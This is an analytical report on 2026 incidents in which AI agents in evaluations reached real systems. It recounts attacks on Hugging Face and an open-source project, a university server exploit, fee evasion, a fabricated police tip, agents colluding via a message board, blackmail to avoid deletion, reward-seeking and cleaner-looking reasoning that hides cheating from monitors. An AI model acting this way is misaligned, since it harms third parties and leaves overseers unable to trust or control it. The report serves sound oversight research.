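AISI is not sure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The deception does not settle the matter, because an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise would still have had to persuade that character. The difficulty of the task does not fully explain the behaviour either. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within its scope, but agents also went out of scope when they had the instructions they needed.

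AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions. But according to OpenAI, AISI had named the systems in scope. It was not reasonable to treat a stranger's software project as one of them.

### Web forms, public data and a false police tip

The next cases were milder, and most were unrelated to hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government. Anthropic kept most of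 the organisations anonymous, at their request and to protect their systems.

The university case comes closest to an intrusion. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation when the tool returned an error. The model examined the server, found a flaw that let it run its own commands there, and used that flaw to complete the calculations. It had permission to use the tool but not to operate the server.

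Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee, once from a local government's property map during an evaluation and once from a state agency during everyday work for an Anthropic researcher. The second case shows that this behaviour can occur even when there is no contest to win or flag to capture.

In another evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to fill in web forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several by mistake because it expected a further confirmation page. An unreleased research model also submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. These look like errors, not attempts to get past a limit. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* relays a *New York Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete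 visa applications through a State Department form, though nobody processed them.

The police tip was a separate case, although the UA.News account merges the two. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and submitted the form. The page described no suspect. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, sharing personal details and sending anything that could do damage. But The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as admitting that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

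The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable and stressed how serious fabricated evidence is in a case with grieving relatives.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. This explanation fits the university server and the paid data well, but not the tip, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, its mistake was doing this on a live police website.

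Under the official definition, the tip would be a control incident if it was significant and broke an implicit rule. It did break one, since employees are expected to know without being told that they must not invent evidence for the police. It is harder to decide whether the breach was significant, because a spam filter kept the tip from having any effect. Anthropic says that the October cases had minimal real-world impact. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Officials announced that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents.

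OpenAI also published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September, according to Fortune. That month, Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

### Escape, misconfiguration and permitted access

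Agents reached outside systems in three ways. In an escape, the agent defeats a barrier that was working as intended or had a flaw its designers did not know about. In a misconfiguration, people leave open a route they believe they closed. With permitted access, people open the route deliberately and the agent misuses it.

| Case | Route | Instructions about limits | Effect | Discovered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
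| o1-preview, 2024 | Misconfiguration, within the test only | Break into one container | Flag taken from the test's own host | OpenAI |
| Opus 4.6, early version | Misconfiguration | No internet access; scope not stated | Control of an outside machine; one person's data read | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Misconfiguration | As above | Hundreds of user records exposed, one account deleted | Anthropic |
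| Mythos 5 on PyPI | Misconfiguration | As above | Malicious code on 15 systems; one database entered | Anthropic |
| Internal research model | Misconfiguration | As above | One company's application entered | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Escape | Use only the specified flaw in one target | Commands run on 41 production servers | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI training run, September | Escape | Outside addresses filtered | Queries to an outside chatbot | OpenAI |
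| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Permitted access | Scope listed; use of the internet not explained | Attempted attack on an open-source project; no known harm | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, university server | Permitted access | Not published | Commands run on the server | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, paid public data | Permitted access | Not published | Data obtained without the fee | Anthropic |
| Haiku 4.5, web forms | Permitted access | Stop before final submission | Several forms submitted | Anthropic |
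| Haiku 4.5, police tip | Permitted access | Forms not ruled out | One false tip, marked as spam | Anthropic |

The companies also use these distinctions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the misconfiguration behind its July incidents with the access that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5. Scientific American also notes that AISI's agents did not break out of their sandboxes. Only the two escapes in the table required an agent to defeat a barrier around the test. In the other cases, agents needed no special skill to get outside the test, although they sometimes needed considerable skill to do damage there.

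How an agent reached real systems matters mainly for prevention. A developer can stop escapes with stronger barriers and catch misconfigurations by checking every connection before a run. When access is deliberate, someone has the harder task of deciding which sites an agent may use and what it may do there. AISI is building finer controls on which parts of the internet its agents can reach. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its safeguards.

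The route is much less informative about the agent's conduct. Mythos 5 attacked strangers through open-source software both at Anthropic, where it had been told it was offline, and at AISI, where it knew it had access. The false belief created by Anthropic's prompt therefore cannot fully explain what it did.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one partner built the tasks behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, and connects this with its earlier reporting on breaches at three AI companies involving a single vendor. It therefore blames the evaluation supply chain more than the individual models. A shared supplier better explains how the accidents happened, since one faulty template can expose many developers at once. But the supplier's mistake only put the models online, and does not explain why one model tried to quit eight times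 while another hunted for cryptocurrency.

### Why a case count is not a failure rate

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. btw.media warns that quoting such a figure as a failure rate would create false precision, since the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. In Anthropic's second search, the figure was seven runs with intrusions out of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models had not changed, because Anthropic had added a vast number of transcripts in which Claude had little or no opportunity to attack anyone.

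A meaningful rate would count only runs in which the agent had a working route to the internet and noticed it. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent had also stalled on its task before it attacked a third party. Anthropic has not published how many runs met those conditions. Six intrusions would be a rate of 10% if only 60 of the 141,006 runs did, and 0.1% if 6,000 did.

The number of intrusions is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed one, and the organisations it reached in July had not detected the attacks on their own. A developer that never searches its transcripts will report no cases. Anthropic and AISI counted different things. Anthropic reported three incidents in six runs, while AISI reported 19 actions in 10 runs, many of them steps in one agent's campaign against one project.

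AISI's figures come closer to a rate because every run offered internet access. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 attempts, compared with 3% of Sol's 35. These percentages apply only to two difficult ranges, with the classifiers off and a faulty prompt in some runs. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

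## Which explanation fits the evidence

The investigators agree on most of what the agents did in 2026, but experts still disagree about why. They mostly debate four explanations: the testers failed to contain a tool built to attack, training had rewarded cheating and persistence, the agents believed they were in a simulation, or the agents knew the limits but gave something else more weight.

### The four explanations

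The containment explanation is that the agents did what anyone should have expected. Developers took models that are good at breaking into systems, told them to break into one, switched off the classifiers and left a route to the outside. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Forrester, a consultancy, argues that OpenAI treated its sandbox as reliable while running models it had pushed to defeat obstacles. It adds that a benchmark that rewards success without penalising boundary violations gives a model a strong incentive to look for unintended routes.

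Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in the same Scientific American article that the tests failed in different ways but all lacked monitoring. That is not quite right for OpenAI, whose tools and staff detected the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings and missed others.

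The training explanation traces the behaviour back months, to when developers rewarded agents for persistence and, unintentionally, for breaking limits. OpenAI accepts much of this. It blames the Hugging Face intrusion on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also reports that training had reinforced some of the behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubts that the cause is specific to one company. He says developers still can't prevent this behaviour, even though they have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to do so.

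According to the simulation explanation, the agents mistook a real company for one that existed only inside an exercise, where an attack would harm nobody. Models spend much of their training in artificial environments, so they are often right to assume they are in one. Anthropic initially explained its own incidents this way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, cites similar findings by Rajamanoharan and Nanda about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often treated a test as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along.

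The remaining explanation, which this report calls the priority explanation, is that the agents understood the limits but went ahead because their goal, or other agents, mattered more to them. Wijk and colleagues explain the Hugging Face attack this way. They found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the group's research on cheating would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers. Anthropic reached a related conclusion about overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview. In the Alignment Forum essay's summary, the model's drive to complete the user's goals outweighed the riskiness of its actions.

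### Effects, attempts and origins

These explanations answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Containment explains why an action had effects. If the imaginary library's organisers leave their own server exposed, an agent that attacks it will get in, and if they secure it, the same agent may try and fail. The organisers need better security in the first case, but in both cases they still have to explain why the agent attacked. Mitchell can therefore be right about the human decisions while Wijk and colleagues are right about the agents.

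Training explains where a tendency came from, while the simulation and priority explanations describe what happened during a run. Only the last two conflict directly, and only when they concern the same agent at the same moment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes them by calling a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was violating the user's intent and proceeded anyway.

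### What each explanation predicts

A stronger version of the containment explanation also makes a claim about motive, which is that the agent is a tool that does what its operator asks with whatever it can reach. If so, it should obey a clear scope, because the scope is part of what the operator asks. Its behaviour should not depend on whether the task is solvable or the target is real.

If training is responsible, the behaviour should appear in situations like the ones that earned rewards, especially when the permitted method fails. A written scope should restrain the model only as far as training taught it to respect one. The model should behave much the same after learning that a target is real if its rewards in training didn't depend on whom its actions would have harmed.

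An agent that believes it is in a simulation should stop once it accepts that its target is real. If an agent instead knows the limits but gives them too little weight, a solvable task, a firmer rule or a real victim should each make violations rarer, but none is certain to prevent them.

| Explanation | Sandbox is sound | Scope is explicit | Task is solvable | Agent learns its target is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
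| Containment, as a claim about motive | Attacks only on what it can reach | Stays in scope | Little change | Little change |
| Training | Attempts continue | Helps if training rewarded respect for scope | Large fall in attempts | Little change |
| Simulation | Attempts continue | Depends on whether the agent treats the rule as part of the exercise | Less reason to look elsewhere | Stops |
| Priority | Attempts continue | Fewer attempts | Large fall in attempts | Fewer attempts, but some continue |

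A sound sandbox prevents outside harm whichever explanation is right, so it is the least useful condition for telling the explanations apart. It does show that agents attempt out-of-scope attacks even when containment holds. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked out-of-scope infrastructure in more than half of OpenAI's planted-flag runs, none of which required an outside victim.

If an agent is only doing what its operator asked, an explicit scope should keep it within bounds. In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, an instruction ruling out internet access almost ended GPT-6 Astra's attacks. But many of the agents at Hugging Face acknowledged the limits in their instructions and carried on, so "you ask it to hack" doesn't adequately explain their behaviour. In other cases a rule fails because it doesn't cover the situation. The Alignment Forum essay cites an experiment by Singh in which Gemini 3 Pro was told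 to use only one tool and broke that rule after the tool stopped working. The violations disappeared when the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed.

Solvability clearly matters, since nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved. Both the training and priority explanations predict this. Both also allow for violations that don't follow a failure. The agent that copied a hidden software library during training, for example, had a legitimate way to finish, but a shortcut can take less effort.

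The best test of the simulation explanation is what happens when the agent learns that its target is real. The explanation does not fit Claude Opus 4.7, which usually recognised that the company it had attacked was real. It partly fits Claude Mythos 5, because a plain statement that the model was on the public internet stopped its planned upload, though weaker evidence made no difference. Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, but the belief may still have depended on the task, since concluding that the world was simulated allowed the model to continue. If so, the simulation explanation describes what Mythos 5 believed, and the priority explanation helps explain why.

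A combination of three explanations best fits the Hugging Face agents' behaviour: training made them likely to probe, they gave the limits too little weight, and poor containment let them do real damage. The training explanation is the least certain of the three, because nobody has retrained the same model without the broken tasks to see whether the behaviour goes away. The simulation explanation adds little for these agents but is necessary for Mythos 5.

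### Measuring whether a model pursues reward

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its scorer rewards behave identically as long as the scorer rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its scorer and lets beliefs about what the scorer rewards guide its behaviour. Scorers include monitors in ordinary use.

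Their method changes the model's beliefs and observes whether its behaviour follows. They start with a trivial choice between two ways of writing repetition in code, a for-loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension. They write synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, which claim that the scorer rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents that claim the reverse. The measure is a subtraction:

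Gap = (how often the first copy writes comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does).

A large positive gap means the model tends to follow the scorer's preference. The researchers need both copies because reading about comprehensions might encourage a model to use them regardless of who is said to like them. If this effect adds 10 percentage points to both copies' rates, subtracting one rate from the other removes it. They train the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in its instructions because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim there, or recognise it as a test.

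They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the scorer tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed less when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the scorer in particular, not to authority in general.

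In a more serious test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then given a task that required the tool.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, if the scorer is said to reward completing the task | Promise broken, if the scorer is said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

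The late version broke its promise almost as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the scorer rewards task completion. So it seems to have put the task first even without the documents, and its behaviour changed only when it came to believe that honesty would be rewarded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) checked its method on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The paper also explains why reward hacking differs from reward-seeking. A model can reward-hack from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing a scorer, while a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

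This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the kind of agent the training explanation requires. It also bears on Turner's argument that trained agents need not pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn reward without representing it, but find that o3 became more responsive to its scorer during training. However, o3 is an old model, the tested versions had no safety training, and nobody has published the same measurement for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

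Those agents did behave like reward-seekers in one respect. A simple habit of submitting any correct flag would have ended the episode early, but they held back because of what they believed about the scorer. Reward-seeking cannot easily explain, however, why some agents risked their own tasks to help others. Explaining that requires assuming that they had either learned a habit of collaborating or gave some weight to their peers' success.

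### What stated reasons can show

Much of the evidence about motive comes from chains of thought, which are better evidence of what an agent knew than of why it acted. An agent that writes that its user authorised only the target server clearly knew about that limit, even if it then exceeded it. But the reason it gives for exceeding the limit may not be the actual reason.

In tests where a model could blackmail someone to prevent its own deletion, Macar and others found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it did so. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses this alongside a result from Hopman and others, who removed one instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Someone who read only the model's reasoning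 could have attributed the blackmail to a survival drive and missed the effect of the prompt.

Transcripts also don't always include the reasons for a model's actions. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, 30–32% of transcripts from the two versions of o3 mentioned the scorer, but 39–42% contained actions aimed at it. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without mentioning the scorer.

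A reassuring statement can also mislead. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because it thinks scorers will reward this, though its answer looks like loyalty to the user. The example is hand-picked, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

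Investigators still need to read a model's reasoning, because it suggests explanations they would not have thought of. Claude Opus 4.5 once fabricated search results when Anthropic gave it defamatory content about the company. This looked like deception, but on closer investigation Anthropic found that the model had taken the content for a prompt injection and was ignoring it, as it had been trained to do. A stated reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the situation.

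In a small example from the Alignment Forum essay, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a change to some code, but a checking program blocked it because of many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model found a workaround that broke its instructions, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The researchers tested this explanation by reducing the number of errors. The workarounds became steadily rarer, as expected if effort was the cause. They also asked the model what someone else should do in the same position, and it never advised leaving the errors unfixed, so it had not misunderstood the task.

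The researchers then let the model choose how closely a reviewer would inspect its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow inspection after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was hiding anything. They also warned that the model might have recognised the test or failed to understand it.

### METR's proposal and the reruns that are missing

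METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the worst ones.

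The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions that investigators should ask. The first is about the behaviour itself: which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about its origins: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

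To answer these questions, outsiders would need to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and observe what changes. It expects a narrower early investigation to establish basic facts and a full one to take weeks or months.

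The outside investigation at OpenAI in August fell well short of the method METR proposed. Its remit excluded training, and the investigators could not query the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could describe the agents' reasoning in detail but not test it. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents come closer, though the company was studying its own models.

The most useful missing tests at Hugging Face would restart an agent from a saved point and change one condition.

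| Change | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| State plainly that the target belongs to an uninvolved company | If the attack stops, the agent had been unaware of this or had not taken it seriously |
| Repair the task so that the intended exploit works | If the attack stops while the outside route stays open, the blocked goal was driving it |
| State that the scorer checks only the flag | If the agent submits the flag it can already generate and leaves Hugging Face alone, it was pursuing a passing score |
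| Remove the other agents' messages | If fewer agents attack, the group's influence mattered |
| Close the network route | If attempts continue, poor containment explains the harm but not the motive |
| Retrain the model without rewarding violations | If attempts become rarer, training was a cause |

The last test takes far more resources than the others because it needs a new training run. The other tests need many reruns. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of unaltered reruns and 40% of altered ones. With 10 reruns of each kind, the standard error of the difference, a measure of its random variation, is about 22 percentage points, so the real difference of 20 points could easily go unnoticed. With 100 of each, the standard error is about 7 points, and the difference should be clear.

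Changing one condition at a time can also exaggerate the importance of each. If the attack required both an impossible task and messages from peers, repairing the task would prevent it, and so would removing the messages. Investigators who ran only one of these tests might think they had found the whole cause. OpenAI described a confluence of events, which implies this kind of dependence, so investigators would need to test combinations as well.

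The incident is hard to reproduce. Investigators need the full message history and a copy of the agent's files, and they can't let the agent attack Hugging Face again. They could have a language model imitate the outside services, but the agent might behave differently if it detected the imitation, which would make the results unreliable as a test of the simulation explanation.

### "Goal", "intent" and "rogue"

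Some of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. It can mean the task the operator wrote down, or whatever the agent's behaviour tends to bring about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That wording attributes the goals to the tasks and leaves open what the agents were pursuing.

Saying that an agent had its own goal is a stronger claim, but it need not imply a human-like mind. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. On that definition, "the agent was pursuing a passing score" is a prediction about what it would do if the scorer changed, and it can be wrong. The essay also reports an objection, which it attributes mostly to Jack Lindsey, that a model may be "split-brained", with one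 part of the network driving an action while another represents disapproval of it. An agent that wrote that an attack was out of scope and then joined it might fit this description, and there may then be no single answer to what it wanted.

"Intent" is more likely to mislead. Forrester uses it for the agents' narrow aim of solving an evaluation, but many readers will take it to mean a wish to do harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His remark is about malice and leaves open whether the agent knew that it had no permission. Fortune suggested that the models may not even have considered their work cheating, but the transcripts published a month later contradict this. The scale METR uses to grade incidents is more precise, since it measures how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its limits, which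 an agent can do without wishing anyone harm.

The argument over "rogue" is partly about the word and partly about the facts. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the term because the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Hobbhahn accepts it for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals. They agree that the agent did not rebel. The instructions limited each agent to a specified flaw, which supports Hobbhahn on whether it did what it was asked. But the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and a reader who sees "rogue" in a headline will probably imagine a machine with plans of its own, so Woodward's caution about the word is sensible.

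## Why prediction and control become harder

Predicting an autonomous cyber agent can mean predicting its goal, its method, or the worst thing it will do in a very large number of runs. Predicting one accurately doesn't help much in predicting the others. The imaginary library's organisers could be sure that an agent will go after the chief librarian's record without knowing which flaw it will exploit. They could also be unaware of the one run in 10,000 in which it attacks the company that hosts the website. Even the goal can surprise an operator, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a passing score more than they were trying to find flaws.

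### Foreseeing success but not moves

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that people could not foresee what minds much smarter than their own would do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) applies this principle to AI systems that design their own successors. If a system could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. The system therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, based on the successor's goals and its ability to achieve them. Similarly, a weak chess player facing a champion can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the champion's moves.

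As an agent becomes more capable, its success can become easier to predict while its method becomes harder to predict. Suppose a weak agent has only one way into a system, which works 30% of the time. The operator can't be sure the agent will succeed, but knows which method it will use. A stronger agent has ten ways in, each with an independent 30% chance of working, and tries them in random order until one works. It succeeds about 97% of the time, but an operator who guesses which way will work is right only about one time in ten.

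Skill makes an agent's method harder to predict when many methods would work. If a chess position has only one winning move, a champion is more predictable than a beginner, who may miss it. Computer networks usually offer many methods, because the number of possible attack chains grows much faster than the number of weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, so its success there is now easy to forecast, but AISI had planted no route and so had no list of steps to expect.

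In chess, it is harmless to predict only who will win, because the rules forbid every move that the loser could object to. A cyber agent's goal rules out far fewer actions, so an operator who knows only that the agent will succeed doesn't know what harm it may do to other people in the process.

### What no checking program can decide

Where people can't foresee an agent's moves, a program can't check them perfectly either, according to *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper imagines a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running it would harm people. It then constructs a program that runs a calculation and harms people only if the calculation finishes. To judge this program correctly, the checker must determine whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method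 can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and delete the library's records if it found one. Mathematicians have tried for more than 250 years to establish whether such a number exists, and the checker would have to settle that question before it could confirm that the program is safe. The argument applies to cyber agents that can write and run code, because they can run programs like this one.

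The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but an operator does not need one. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as they have for seL4, a working operating system kernel. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, which means rejecting many harmless programs but never approving a harmful one. Time limits also help, because an agent with a token budget must eventually stop. In principle, a tester could find out what such an agent will do by running it in a perfect copy of its surroundings, but this is less useful in practice because nobody has a perfect copy of the internet.

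The most useful restriction is on the agent's surroundings. To prove that an agent cannot reach a stranger's server, an engineer has to verify that the barrier between them holds whatever the agent computes. Dullien's plain-table server is simple enough for such a proof, but a barrier that lets agents install software through a shared repository is much harder to verify. Despite its title, the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is a reason to give up only on a perfect general checker and is compatible with containing agents in this way.

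### The arithmetic of rare violations

Without a proof, evaluators have to rely on samples of an agent's behaviour, which reveal little about rare actions. If an agent breaks its limits in one run in 10,000 on average, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Expected violations | Chance of seeing none | Chance of at least one |
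|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

If an agent commits a violation about once in 10,000 runs, even a careful evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will see no violations about 90% of the time. A developer who then makes 50,000 runs will have at least one about 99% of the time. Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. That is enough runs to find behaviour that occurs once in a few hundred, but they will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in 10,000.

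After 1,000 runs without a violation, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of runs). A rate of 0.3% would still produce about 150 violations in 50,000 runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a violation. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $5 million.

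Evaluators are much more likely to detect violations if they know the conditions under which they happen. Suppose that 1% of tasks are broken, and that the agent violates its limits in 1% of its runs on broken tasks and never on other tasks. Its overall violation rate is again one in 10,000, but 300 runs on broken tasks alone would reveal at least one violation about 95% of the time. Knowing which condition to test is difficult. OpenAI built its planted-flag test, which targets one such condition, only after the Hugging Face intrusion had drawn attention to that condition.

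### When agents can communicate

The table is based on the assumption that runs don't affect each other. If agents can leave messages for each other, one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, as it did on the message board before the Hugging Face attack.

If 1,000 isolated agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a violation, they will produce an average of 0.1 violations. If the agents are connected and 600 of them join in whenever any agent starts, the average rises to about 57, because the group occasionally produces 600 violations at once. The chance that no agent starts is still about 90%, so most tests of the connected group will show no violations, just like most tests of isolated agents. The figure of 600 is hypothetical, but over 90% of the agents that had been on OpenAI's board for some hours did join the attack.

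A test of 1,000 connected agents provides only one observation of how such a group behaves. To learn how often groups go wrong, evaluators would need to test many separate groups. Keeping groups separate is difficult when messages outlast a run. In July, agents found material that earlier agents had left behind. Even without communication, runs can fail together if they use copies of the same model on the same broken task.

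Communication can also restrain agents. One agent on the board vetoed another's plan to deceive a dataset's owner by email. The effect on agents' average behaviour depends on which messages spread, and at Hugging Face the proposals to attack spread much further than the objections.

### Models that recognise a test

More test runs do not help if the agent behaves differently in situations it classifies as tests. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which used elaborate scenarios where the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), the model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised the test in many cases where it did not mention it. The company therefore did not trust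 the results as a guide to the model's behaviour in real extreme situations.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the model as substantially more aligned overall than its predecessor. Nine months later, the model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. These facts are compatible because a system card mostly describes a model's typical behaviour and a few extreme situations that its developer thought of, and inventing evidence on a stranger's web form was neither.

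Test recognition seems to be more common in newer models. In OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, GPT-6 Astra's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Evaluators cannot correct for this by adding a safety margin, because suspicion can distort results in either direction. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than it would in use, while a model in a hacking exercise may behave worse if it thinks its targets are simulated. Anthropic blames its own incidents partly on models wrongly believing that targets were simulated, and partly on recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A more realistic test would reduce the distortion, but several of the incidents happened because hacking tests were made more realistic by connecting them to real systems.

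### What monitors can read

Monitoring agents during use should catch some of what testing misses, and reading their chain of thought has been one of the best ways to monitor them. But OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less incriminating than Sol's, so a monitor reading it will find less evidence of bad intentions, whether Astra has fewer of them or merely writes less about them.

Training could cause the second outcome. If a model's reward depends partly on what its reasoning looks like, the model can learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model penalised for writing about cheating went on cheating but wrote about it less. Developers therefore try to avoid grading the reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report,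 says that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to such pressure "quite a lot". It also mentions a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

Some agents have also tried to avoid notice, so an absence of alerts does not prove that nothing happened.

Developers also have far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic's automatic filter selected 9.2 million transcripts for review, and one person spending ten minutes on each would need about 770 years of full-time work. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the volume of data had led AI companies to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

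Human reviewers then see only what the monitors select. A monitor and an agent from the same model family may also misjudge the same things, as when Sol adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it summarised.

### How long detection and notification took

When a violation reaches somebody else's system, two delays matter. Detection delay is the time between the agent's action and the developer's discovery of it, which better monitoring shortens. Notification delay is the time between that discovery and the developer telling the people affected, which depends on how quickly the company investigates and decides.

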